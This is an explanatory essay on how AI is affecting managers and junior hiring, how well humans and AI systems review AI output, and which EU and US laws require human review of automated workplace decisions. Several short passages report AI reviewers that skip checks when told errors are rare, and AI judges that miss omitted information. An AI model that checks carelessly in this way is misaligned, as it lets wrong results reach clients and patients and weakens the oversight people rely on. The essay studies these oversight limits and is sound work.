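In October 2024, the research and advisory company Gartner forecast that through 2026 a fifth of organizations would use AI to flatten their structure, removing more than half of their middle-management positions. If those organizations were of average size, the forecast implied that AI would eliminate more than 10% of all middle-management jobs.

With less than a month of 2026 left, Gartner's forecast looks wrong. The 6.1% fall in managerial positions includes losses from all causes, and most of the period it covers came before the forecast. Block would be one of the best examples, but it published its plan only in March 2026 and described it as an early attempt. If a fifth of organizations were making big changes, the people who run them should also notice. But when ZEW, a German economic research institute, surveyed firms in mid-2026, about two thirds of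 respondents expected AI to have no effect on their hiring of experienced staff over the next two years.

Gartner's predictions about tasks were more accurate. It expected AI to automate scheduling, reporting and performance monitoring, and the OECD's employer survey found that many firms already use software for scheduling and monitoring, though not always AI. Most of those firms seem to have kept their managers.

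Demand for people who can lead has held up better than demand for other staff. In Revelio Labs' *AI is increasing the value of leadership* (2026), job postings that asked for leadership skills fell 8% in a year, while other postings fell 20%. Middle-management postings were the most likely to have added the requirement. Revelio Labs suggests that when AI does more of the routine work, people spend more time checking output, handling exceptions and coordinating. However, the leadership category also includes postings for jobs such as a senior engineer who will mentor others. The figures are therefore consistent with firms wanting more supervision without necessarily hiring more managers to do it, much as Block does with its player-coaches.

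### The case that beginners lose out first

The most prominent evidence that AI is hurting young workers comes from Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who reported in August 2026 that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Rost and Stephany (2026) note in *Will AI Replace Juniors?* that there was no comparable gap among experienced workers. The Stanford paper's title begins "No Widespread Displacement", so the researchers don't see a general collapse in jobs.

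Lichtinger and Hosseini (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, compared American firms that had advertised for people to introduce generative AI with firms that hadn't. Junior employment fell at the adopting firms relative to the others, mainly because they hired fewer juniors, while senior employment kept growing. Young people can therefore lose job opportunities without anyone being dismissed, whereas the evidence on middle managers includes many layoffs.

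Revelio Labs' own postings data also look different after 2024. Revelio Labs (2025) found in August that openings for entry-level jobs that typically require some college were over 35% below their January 2023 level and still falling, while openings above entry level had begun a slight recovery. *External job moves slow as hiring thresholds rise*, a later Learning News report on American white-collar workers, reported that employers had cut junior hiring more than mid-level or senior hiring.

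Results from other countries are mixed. The Banque de France found in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in AI-exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, but it did not detect a fall in total employment. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

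However, most experienced workers don't manage anyone, so a study that finds juniors doing worse than seniors may show nothing about supervisors. Software job postings allow a closer comparison. In a separate analysis, Revelio Labs (2025) measured how far postings for particular roles fell between early 2023 and early 2025, relative to white-collar postings overall.

| Role | What the person mainly does | Fall relative to all white-collar postings |
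|---|---|---|
| Software developer | Writes the code | 2.05 times |
| Delivery manager | Gets the project finished on schedule | 1.93 times |
| QA tester | Checks that the code works | 1.75 times |
| Project administrator | Keeps the project's plans and records | 1.73 times |

If white-collar postings fell by 20%, for example, postings for developers fell by 41%, for delivery managers by 39% and for testers by 35%. Demand for the people who write software fell slightly more than demand for the people who manage or check it. The bottom-up assumption predicts this order, but the differences are too small to support it strongly. The similar falls look more like an industry cutting whole projects, since a firm that cancels a project needs neither its developers nor its delivery manager. Coding agents have also improved greatly since early 2025.

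### What employers say they would do

Rost and Stephany tested one reason firms might hire fewer beginners, which is that AI is good at the simple tasks beginners usually get. They asked managers at 1,435 German firms to imagine a long-term need for extra capacity to do entry-level work. About half read that the work was standardized, such as maintaining data or answering recurring customer questions. The others read that it required judgment and knowledge of the context, such as preparing recommendations for individual customers.

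The managers then rated how likely they were to use AI instead of hiring somebody, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). The average was 3.2 for the standardized work and about half a point lower for the complex work. They also rated how important it was for a person to check the AI's output, which averaged 4.3 out of 5 for the standardized work and 0.15 points higher for the complex work. On this evidence, beginners are at risk because of the tasks they do, and a firm that gives them more complex tasks has less reason to replace them.

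Before reading about the imaginary job, the managers also said how they expected AI to affect their real hiring over the next two years.

| Expected effect of AI on hiring | Entry-level staff | Experienced staff |
|---|---|---|
| Less hiring | 31.3% | 24.9% |
| No effect | 63% | 65% |
| More hiring | 5.5% | 10.1% |

Rost and Stephany had predicted that firms would want more experienced people, partly to check the AI's work. But more managers expected to reduce their hiring of experienced people than to increase it. The outlook for beginners was worse. A firm that stops hiring beginners may later run short of people trained to review the AI's work.

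The survey recorded expectations, and most respondents were probably senior people predicting what would happen to those below them. In an earlier round, about 73% of respondents were chief executives or board members. The question about experienced staff also didn't distinguish department heads from skilled technicians. The survey is good evidence that German employers see beginners as easier to replace, but it doesn't show whether they would sooner cut a team or its leader.

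### Over-hiring, interest rates and remote work

Postings for middle managers peaked in April 2022, seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Federal Reserve had begun raising interest rates that March, and many technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. A company that grows quickly adds managers for its new teams, then no longer needs them when it shrinks. Amazon cut 14,000 corporate jobs in late 2025 to "reduce bureaucracy" and "remove organizational layers", Munis reports. Months earlier, its chief executive had complained about middle managers who "want to put their fingerprint on everything", a complaint executives could have made decades before ChatGPT.

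Measuring from the peak also exaggerates the decline. If a firm usually advertises 100 management jobs a year, advertised 150 in 2022 and now advertises 87, its postings are down 42% from the 2022 peak but only 13% from the usual level.

The evidence about young workers has similar problems. Jobs that AI can do can often be done from home, and employers may be hiring fewer beginners because they find them harder to train remotely. Rost and Stephany cite a study by Lambert and Schindler that found a weaker link between AI and falling junior hiring after accounting for remote work. In Germany, Arntz and colleagues found no statistically significant link between AI exposure and young people's employment after accounting for remote work and the recession, and they consider the recession the main cause of the decline.

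Findings on job postings also differ. The New York Federal Reserve's *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026) reports little sign of a distinct AI-driven decline in American postings. According to Rost and Stephany, Ando and colleagues used data from 110 economies and found that postings fell more in exposed occupations, but not significantly more for junior jobs than for senior ones.

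Block's job cuts have several overlapping causes. The company had 13,000 employees in late 2023, when Dorsey wrote that its staff had grown far faster than its business. It cut about 1,000 jobs in January 2024 and 931 in March 2025. Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) notes that the company had been restructuring since 2024 while its share price lagged. In early February 2026, *Dorsey’s Block cutting up to 10% of staff in efficiency push* (Mascarenhas and Mason, 2026) reported plans for a much smaller reduction than the one Dorsey announced less than three weeks later.

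AI tools can't have improved enough in three weeks to explain the difference between 10% and 40%. Block's finance chief, Amrita Ahuja, told Fortune (2026) that the large cut was "not an overnight decision" and followed about 18 months of using the company's own AI agent, goose. Both accounts may be partly right. Block had already shrunk from 13,000 to about 10,000 people before the February layoffs, correcting at least some of its over-hiring, and AI gave its leaders a reason to think they could cut much further. They also had a reason to emphasize AI in public. Block's shares jumped more than 20% before the market opened the next day, and investors would probably have been less pleased to hear that it still employed thousands of people it didn't need.

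### Managers as gatekeepers

Managers can also influence how quickly AI reaches their own teams. In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with 2,000 people in the United States and the United Kingdom who supervised at least one employee. Each watched a video of about two minutes that summarized evidence that AI makes workers more productive, summarized evidence that it displaces them, or, in the control group, gave neutral facts about AI companies.

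Managers who saw the video about displacement were less willing to adopt AI or argue for it at work, by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. About two in three of them scored below the control group's average, compared with half of the control group. The video about productivity had no significant effect on average, probably because most managers already believed its message. Over 70% had positive feelings about AI before the experiment, and only 13% expected it to displace labor.

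One reason managers have kept their jobs in firms where software could do more of the supervising may be that executives who buy an AI system still need somebody lower down to get people to use it. Managers can also obstruct such systems, as Amazon's warehouse managers did when they overrode its staffing software. Merritt and colleagues cite a similar case from Pakistan, where workers in soccer-ball factories misled the owners about a cost-saving technology and kept most factories from adopting it.

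The experiment doesn't show that managers were protecting themselves. The video was about workers in general, and a manager might hold back out of concern for the team or to avoid disruption. The experiment also measured intentions just after a short video, and those intentions may fade. And managers who act as gatekeepers can't stop a chief executive who is willing to dismiss them, as Dorsey did.

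Besides slowing adoption, the video about displacement led managers to lower their staffing plans by 0.2 standard deviations. The effect was larger among managers who had expected to hire more people. Merritt and colleagues suggest that these managers wanted to keep things as they were. If managers do act this way, they protect the people already on the team, including themselves, but leave fewer openings for applicants, many of whom are looking for their first job.

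## What happens to the people left to oversee the AI

Supervisors who keep their jobs, and many workers who never managed anyone, now spend part of the day checking AI's work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 AI agent systems in use, 74% of which relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. Even diligent reviewers can do this badly, especially when errors are rare, when they feel that someone else is responsible, when they have too much to check, or when they no longer do the work themselves.

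### Watching for errors that seldom come

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described much of the problem decades before AI agents existed. She examined industrial plants where automatic controls ran the process and a human operator watched for faults. Experiments had found that even highly motivated people can watch for a rare event for only about half an hour. An alarm can detect faults instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

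Bainbridge also saw a contradiction in the job itself. Managers install automatic controls because they make better decisions than the operator, then ask the operator to check those decisions. If the computer uses more factors than a person can follow, the operator can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The argument is weaker where checking the work is much easier than doing it.

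Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, when people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they miss something the machine didn't flag. An insurance clerk makes an error of commission by paying a claim that software wrongly recommended, and an error of omission by overlooking a forged receipt because no warning appeared. Explanations from the AI can make people rely on it more, but they help when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone.

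People also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, looked for the same effect in a hospital. Over nine months they slipped 50 breast scans with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists, which brought the share of scans showing cancer to about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the 50 cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 scans in a laboratory, where half the scans showed cancer, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the hospital were found by all six.

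The likely explanation is that people who expect to find nothing stop searching sooner and need stronger evidence before they raise an alarm. This usually makes sense, since most odd shadows are harmless. The hospital comparison is imperfect because the six radiologists knew they were in a study and their laboratory readings affected no patients. But nobody could make cancer common in a real clinic without the staff noticing. The effect varies with the task. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no such effect even among novices, perhaps because the images were fairly easy to read.

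If Wolfe's figures applied to AI output, a better AI would make its reviewer worse but still let fewer errors through:

| Errors in 1,000 pieces of work | Reviewer misses | Errors caught | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 7% | 465 | 35 |
| 10 | 30% | 7 | 3 |

The better AI is clearly preferable here. But a firm may test its reviewers on batches full of planted errors, see them catch 93%, and wrongly count on that rate in ordinary work. The difference between 93% and 70% matters a great deal where one error can kill somebody.

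Tests with AI-written material give similar or worse results. In a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, cited in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, and fewer as the session went on. Knowing how AI fails may not be enough protection. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial in which wrong advice from an AI model misled even physicians who had trained in AI literacy. These results show that people often miss AI's mistakes, but not how much of that comes from trusting a machine, since the physicians reviewing messages might have missed as many errors in a colleague's drafts.

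### When the AI has a job title

Reviewers may also check less if they think of the AI as a colleague who is responsible for its own mistakes. In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, Krass describes a manager whose organization had named an AI agent Kevin. When something went wrong, people asked why Kevin had made a mistake. Nobody can discipline an AI agent, so when people blame it, no one faces consequences for the mistake.

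Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, tested whether such labels change how carefully managers check. They surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, of whom 813 completed the experiment and passed an attention check. Each had 20 minutes to review up to five job descriptions or budget documents with planted errors. The documents were the same across groups, but a third of the managers read that they themselves had used an AI tool to write them, a third that an AI employee called ALEX-3 had written them, and a third that a human employee called Alex had written them.

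The label made no statistically significant difference to any main outcome across the whole sample. A difference appeared among the 23% of surveyed managers who said their firms already listed AI agents on an organization or workflow chart.

| Managers at firms with AI on the chart | Told "AI tool" | Told "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Error-finding score, from 0 to 1 | 0.44 | about 0.37 |
| Asked for another review | 50% | about 72% |
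| Share of responsibility they gave themselves | 51% | about 42% |
| Share of responsibility they gave the AI | 19% | about 27% |

The score fell by 16%, and requests for another review rose by 44%. The score, known as F1, combines the share of errors a manager found (R) with the share of the manager's flags that were right (P):

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R).

A manager who flags five passages in documents with ten errors, and is right about four of them, has a precision of 0.8, a recall of 0.4 and a score of 0.53. The share of errors found fell from 37% with the "tool" label to about 30% without it. Managers missed most of the errors even with the label, which may be a bigger problem for their employers than the label itself.

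In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles described the extra review requests as managers "just kind of kicking it down the road." But the experiment rewarded managers for requesting another review if they had caught fewer than half the errors, and penalized them if they had caught more. Most of these managers probably caught fewer than half, so asking was often the right choice. The "employee" label raised the share of this group who chose correctly by roughly 17 percentage points. It seems to have made them worse at checking but more likely to get help when they needed it.

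The subgroup result is uncertain, and the evidence on requests for review is stronger. If 23% of the 713 managers with error scores worked at such firms, the subgroup has about 164 people, or 55 for each label. The label lowered scores by 0.084 more at these firms than at others, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.16, so the true difference could be large or close to zero.

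Testing many outcomes also makes a chance finding more likely. The experiment's public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), lists five kinds of main outcome. With five independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Wiles and colleagues don't mention correcting for this, though several of their results point the same way, which makes pure luck less likely. The registration's public part doesn't mention the org-chart subgroup, and the full analysis plan is private, so outsiders can't check whether the researchers chose the subgroup before seeing the data.

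The researchers assigned the labels at random, but they couldn't randomly assign which firms put AI on their charts. Firms that did so were larger and more often in technology, and the managers who responded from them were more junior. Wiles and colleagues found that firm size, the technology industry and daily AI use didn't produce the same pattern, but some other difference might. The result justifies repeating the experiment with more managers from such firms, but 16% isn't yet a reliable estimate of the harm from giving an AI a job title.

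Some summaries have dropped these qualifications. *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), published by BCG, the consulting firm whose researchers worked on the study, reports that managers "identified 18% fewer errors" when the AI was labeled an employee, and doesn't limit this to the subgroup. HCAMag's article on a July version of the paper gives the 16% figure and says the label barely mattered for most managers.

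### More decisions than hours

Even an attentive reviewer who accepts responsibility can run out of time. Suppose an AI agent makes 400 decisions a day, such as whether to pay an insurance claim, and a proper check takes two minutes. Checking them all would take 13.3 hours. In an eight-hour day without a break, one person can check 240. One supervisor can therefore fully oversee only 0.6 of an agent, whereas a supervisor of people usually oversees several workers.

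The reviewer has to skip some decisions, skim them all or check a sample. Which loses least depends on how quickly a check starts to find errors. Huang and colleagues assume in their model that checking has diminishing returns, because the obvious mistakes turn up early. Suppose t minutes of checking find

share of errors caught = 1 − 0.2^(t/2),

which is 80% after two minutes. A reviewer who skims all 400 decisions has 1.2 minutes for each and catches 62% of the errors. One who checks 240 properly, chosen at random, catches 80% of the errors in 60% of the decisions, or 48% overall. Skimming wins.

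Suppose instead that a reviewer needs the first minute to understand the case and can find errors only in the second. A full check still catches 80% of errors, while the skimmer has 0.2 minutes of useful time left for each decision and catches about 28%. Fully checking a sample now works much better than skimming everything. Most work that people hand to AI agents is probably closer to this second scenario, because a reviewer can't make much sense of a claim or a code change without knowing what it is for. A random sample also lets the firm estimate how many errors remain in the unchecked decisions, which it couldn't do if reviewers skipped whatever looked fine, because a polished document can still be wrong.

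Reviewers may also check too little where checking matters most. Huang and colleagues cite research in which people relied more on AI for harder and less predictable tasks, even where it was less accurate, and other work in which people checked less carefully under time pressure.

A more accurate AI doesn't always reduce the reviewers' workload much. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To make the final results reliable 76% of the time, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. With 400 two-minute decisions a day, that means 5.2 hours of reviewing instead of 3.9, a difference that a firm could not have predicted from the systems' accuracy alone.

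Nobody has a good general figure for how many agents one person can supervise. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) calls it crucial to establish how many an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors. That number will depend on how many decisions need a person, so a limit such as "ten agents per reviewer" would mean little by itself.

### Losing the ability to check

Reviewers usually learned to judge the work by doing it, and they may get worse at judging it once AI does the work for them. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In a 2025 study that Sánchez reviews, the share of unassisted examinations in which doctors found adenomas fell from 28.4% before their clinics introduced AI assistance to 22.4% afterwards.

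The study compared two periods and had no control group, so changes in the patients or the clinics' workload could explain some of the fall. Sánchez treats the result as a reason to investigate, not as proof that AI erodes skill. The doctors may also do better overall with AI. In a separate randomized trial of 685 patients, AI assistance raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. Losing unaided skill does harm when the system is down, or when it misses something and the doctor is the only other check.

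Bainbridge expected this kind of decline. An experienced plant operator who has spent months only watching the controls may be out of practice when the controls fail, and running the plant then takes more skill than usual. The most reliable automatic systems may therefore need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

People who step in also lack current information. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A developer who has to approve hundreds of an agent's actions in an afternoon seldom has time for similar preparation, and may not know what the agent has already changed, or why, even if they are able to do the work themselves.

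The longer-term worry is that if firms hire fewer beginners because AI does the entry-level work, as some appear to be doing, fewer people will gain the experience needed to check that work. Bainbridge reported a related concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, which later operators couldn't be expected to have. Deloitte's *The work chart vs. org chart* makes a similar point about coordination, which has traditionally trained junior employees as well as occupying managers. A consultancy's opinion is weak evidence, but the mechanism it describes is simple.

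Suppose a firm hires 20 beginners a year and a quarter of them become reviewers after eight years, so it gains five reviewers a year. If it now hires only ten beginners a year, the number of new reviewers will also halve, but not for eight years. Until then the cut seems harmless, because the firm's reviewers will all have started before it. Each firm also has a reason to let other firms train beginners and then hire them once they are trained, which works only while some firms are still training people.

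Hiring enough beginners wouldn't prevent a shortage of reviewers if those beginners learn less. *Trusting the Tool* cites research on AI-assisted office work in which people who received fluent help felt they understood a great deal but learned the least. The predicted shortage may not happen, though. AI may improve so much in eight years that firms need few human reviewers, or firms may find ways to teach judgment without years of routine work.

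### What people may gain by checking less

Giving up routine checks can also make people better supervisors. For example, a manager who no longer reviews every refund has time to find out why so many customers request them. Bainbridge cites a study in which a computer aid worsened performance because the operator still made every decision and then had to check the computer as well.

Breast cancer screening provides the best evidence. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, which Sánchez also reviews, radiologists either had AI support or followed the standard practice of reading each scan twice. With AI support, the clinics found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard practice, and the reading workload was 44% lower. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common with AI support, so the clinics don't seem to have missed more cases by spending less time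 on reading. The trial didn't measure deaths, and reading scans is a narrower task than most supervision.

Filtering could also make the remaining checks more effective by making errors more common among the decisions people review. Suppose 1,000 decisions contain ten errors, and an AI check clears 900 decisions, including one of the bad ones. The reviewer now sees 100 decisions with nine errors, an error rate of 9% instead of 1%, and has time to look at each properly, but never sees the tenth error. This is an improvement if the reviewer would otherwise have missed three of the ten, unless the error the AI cleared is serious enough to ruin the firm.

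People also seem to review some things better than others. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than commands, which is some reason to shift human review toward plans and exceptions. But Bainbridge argued that removing the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder. An insurance clerk who never sees an ordinary claim, for example, may find it harder to recognize an odd one.

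Human judgment may not add much even to a difficult case. Sánchez describes a trial in which doctors who could consult OpenAI's GPT-4, a model from 2023, scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, against 74% for doctors without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. This was a single trial with written cases, and the doctors used the model as an aid rather than reviewing its answers. Still, letting a person overrule a system that is right more often can produce worse results than using the system alone. Assigning people to exceptions therefore makes the most sense where they know something the AI doesn't, such as what a customer was promised or why last month's plan failed.

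### Complaints from below

Supervisors also learn about errors from the people they supervise. If software sets an impossible picking rate and seven pickers get unfair warnings, they have a strong reason to find out why. At the café in Stockholm, baristas told their AI manager that they couldn't cook the eggs it had ordered. Such complaints help catch the AI's mistakes without extra checking, and they come from people who know the work and are affected by those mistakes.

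Complaints are an incomplete check because workers have little reason to report an undeserved bonus, so scores that are too high are harder to catch than scores that are too low. Workers who fear for their jobs may also keep quiet, and those who speak up need someone with the power to change the system. Wikipedia's editors had a body with that power, but the restaurant crew who wondered why the same colleague always worked at the bar did not.

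When AI supervises AI, the supervised agent may not complain at all, since it loses no pay or sleep by following an absurd instruction. *Intelligent AI Delegation* suggests that something like an authority gradient, a difference in standing that keeps juniors from challenging a senior, may also arise between AI agents. In Srinivasan and colleagues' hospital experiment, telling the AI coders to report safety concerns didn't reliably help.

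AI reviewers can also be too trusting. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a test, apparently with AI models as the reviewers, in which 30% of the drafts were faulty. When the reviewers were given the true figure, they looked something up in all 40 reviews, and no wrong number reached the client. When they were given a false figure of 3%, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong number reached the client in 22.5% of cases. A human client might eventually notice the error and complain, but only after it had caused harm.

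Some errors are especially likely to go unnoticed when no person checks the work. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* found that AI judges of clinical notes were particularly bad at noticing missing information, and none of five kinds of remedy made them usable for this task. The physicians who reviewed AI-drafted messages also missed many errors, but they caught omissions about as often as other errors. A nurse who knows the patient might see at once that a note leaves out an allergy. If one AI writes the note, another approves it and a third orders the drugs, the patient may be the first person with a reason to object.

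AI agents can raise alarms, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in Vaid's experiments, but somebody has to read their reports, which adds to the reviewer's 400 decisions.

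## What the law requires of a human reviewer

People who check AI's decisions often miss many of its mistakes, yet several laws rely on them to protect workers. Depending on the law, a person may have to make the decision, review it afterwards or just be able to override the software. Some of the strictest rules did not yet apply in December 2026.

| Rule | What a person must do | Whom it protects | Does it apply in December 2026? |
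|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 (EU) | Make decisions with serious effects, or step in on request where an exception lets software decide | Anyone whose personal data the decision uses | Yes, since 2018 |
| Platform Work Directive (EU) | Decide on suspensions and dismissals, and review other important decisions on request | People who get work through apps | Only where a country has passed its own law |
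| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (EU) | Oversee the system, with the power to override it | Applicants and workers affected by high-risk AI | No, from December 2, 2027 |
| California privacy regulations | In some cases, hear an appeal against a decision made by software | Applicants and workers at larger businesses | Not for existing systems, which have until January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois Human Rights Act | Nothing, but the employer must disclose its use of AI and avoid discrimination | Applicants and employees | Yes, since January 2026 |

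### Decisions made by software alone

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. A dismissal clearly has such an effect, while an instruction to move to another aisle probably doesn't.

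Three exceptions allow software to decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorizes it, or if the person explicitly consents. Regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse their employer, so employers can rarely rely on consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the worker can still ask for a person to step in, give their side and contest the decision.

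Article 22 is therefore aimed at level 3 on the scale of who decides. An employer can't avoid it by having somebody click "confirm", according to guidelines that European data protection authorities finalized in 2018. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. A person who routinely applies the software's output without influencing the result doesn't count, just as a manager who publishes a rota unread doesn't count in the paired test.

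Buying the score from another company doesn't necessarily avoid Article 22 either. In the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a German credit agency was making an automated decision when it calculated a credit score, if lenders drew strongly on that score. The same reasoning could apply to a vendor that scores job applicants for employers who rarely depart from the ranking.

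Article 22 does little about bad rules that a person applies conscientiously. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, point out that a system can comply with data protection law and still impose unreasonable targets or unfair schedules. A warehouse manager who reads every warning and listens to every picker is making human decisions, even if nobody could meet the target of 40 orders an hour.

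### The Uber and Ola judgments

The best-known test of real human involvement comes from three linked judgments of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal in April 2023, two against Uber and one against Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company. Drivers brought the cases with support from a British drivers' union and Worker Info Exchange, which helps workers obtain their data. They sued in the Netherlands because the companies responsible for their data were based there.

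One case concerned drivers in Britain and Portugal whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber used software to look for suspicious patterns of use. According to Uber, staff on a risk team in Krakow, Poland, then investigated, and two of them had to agree before the company closed an account. In 2021 a lower court accepted that these were human decisions.

The Court of Appeal disagreed and found that the staff's involvement was not much more than a symbolic act. Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the reviewers had, and the drivers had no chance to put their case to the reviewers. Using two reviewers didn't help Uber's case because it couldn't show that either had done more than go along with the software.

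The other two cases were mainly about what the companies had to tell drivers. The court ordered Uber to explain how it used their data in automated decisions about matters such as pay. Ola had to explain its use of earnings profiles and "fraud probability scores", which estimated how likely a driver was to cheat. Both companies cited trade secrets, but the court did not accept this as a reason to withhold the information altogether.

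The drivers did not get their explanations immediately after winning. In October 2023 an Amsterdam court found that Uber had not fully complied with the order about the closed accounts, and held it liable for €584,000 in penalties.

The judgments make fairly clear what evidence employers need, such as records of reviewers' training and of a conversation with the worker. But a company could produce all of this evidence and still have reviewers who miss most errors. The court examined whether people had really taken part in the decisions, which is easier to establish than whether they did it well.

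### Stricter rules for app workers

The EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive goes further for couriers, drivers and others who get work through apps. Only a person may decide to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account or contract, or make another decision that does equivalent harm. A worker's consent doesn't let the platform leave these decisions to software, as it can under Article 22.

The directive also entitles workers to an explanation of any decision that an automated system made or supported, and to written reasons for the most serious ones by the day they take effect. Workers can also ask for a review, and the platform must reply in writing, with reasons, within two weeks. If the decision infringes the worker's rights, the platform must correct it, or pay compensation if it can't.

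Platforms must employ enough people to oversee their automated systems, and those people must have the competence, training and authority to override the systems' decisions. A platform may not dismiss or discipline them for overriding a decision. This protection matters if people have to defend their decisions only when they disagree with the software, as Lee and colleagues found. At least every two years, the platform must also evaluate how its automated decisions affect workers and involve workers' representatives in the evaluation.

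These protections cover self-employed workers as well as employees, but few of the roughly 43 million people who work through platforms in the EU can rely on them yet. Member states had until December 2, 2026, to write the directive into national law. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026), a Hungarian summary of EUobserver's reporting, says that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had implemented parts of the directive. Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) reports that Germany had not published a draft law by late September.

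*EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) notes that the late countries risk fines. That doesn't immediately help a courier in Berlin, because a directive instructs governments, and workers generally can't enforce it against a private company until their country has passed a law. Until then, the courier has to rely on Article 22 and existing national law.

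### Oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers ordinary employees as well. It treats AI as high-risk if employers use it to recruit, promote or dismiss people, to monitor and evaluate them, or to assign tasks based on their behavior or personal traits. Articles 14 and 26 divide responsibility for human oversight between the company that makes such a system and the employer that uses it.

Article 14 requires the maker to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, override the system and stop it. Article 26 requires the employer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The employer must also tell workers and their representatives before it starts using the system.

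None of this requires a person to approve each decision. The act requires two people to confirm each match made by certain systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, but it has no such rule for dismissals. An employer could probably comply by having a trained manager monitor a scoring system and correct it when necessary, although Article 22 would still apply to any serious decision based on the scores.

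These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect six days earlier and postponed them. The rules for employment systems now apply from December 2, 2027, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard.

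The omnibus left Articles 14 and 26 unchanged but softened a training duty that already applied. Employers must now take measures to help their staff understand AI, but they don't have to guarantee "any specific level" of understanding, according to the amended text published in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Companies can therefore have people oversee AI today without showing that those people know how it fails.

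### Parliament's request for a wider law

Even when the AI Act applies in full, it won't cover every tool that manages workers. A program that finds the cheapest rota from staff availability may not count as AI, or may not use the kind of personal information that would make it high-risk. Aloisi and De Stefano want common rules for all workplaces, including a right to independent human review and a duty to suspend harmful systems.

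In December 2025, the European Parliament similarly asked for a directive on algorithmic management that would ensure transparency, human oversight and consultation of workers (Pape, *Towards a quality jobs act*, 2026). Parliament can't propose such a law itself because that is the European Commission's job. The Commission replied by letter on March 10, 2026 (European Commission, *Quality in employment and working conditions*, 2026).

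The Commission has since taken up the subject in its planned Quality Jobs Act. It consulted unions and employers until September 28 on several topics, including how to make automated decisions "more transparent and human-centred", according to the European Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026). The Commission was expected to publish the proposal on December 15, according to Teraz.sk's *Odborári žiadajú EK prepracovať zákon o kvalitných pracovných miestach* (2026). Parliament and the member states' governments would then still have to agree on it.

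### American states

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 22. California came close to passing one for discipline and dismissal. SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", would have barred employers from relying solely on software for those decisions. If an employer relied mainly on software, a person would have had to review its output and gather other relevant information, such as the worker's personnel file or a manager's evaluation.

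That requirement is more specific than Article 22's because the reviewer must consider information beyond what the system displays. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025, objecting that its notification requirements were unfocused and would cover even innocuous tools. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 7, introduced a successor, SB 947, in 2026.

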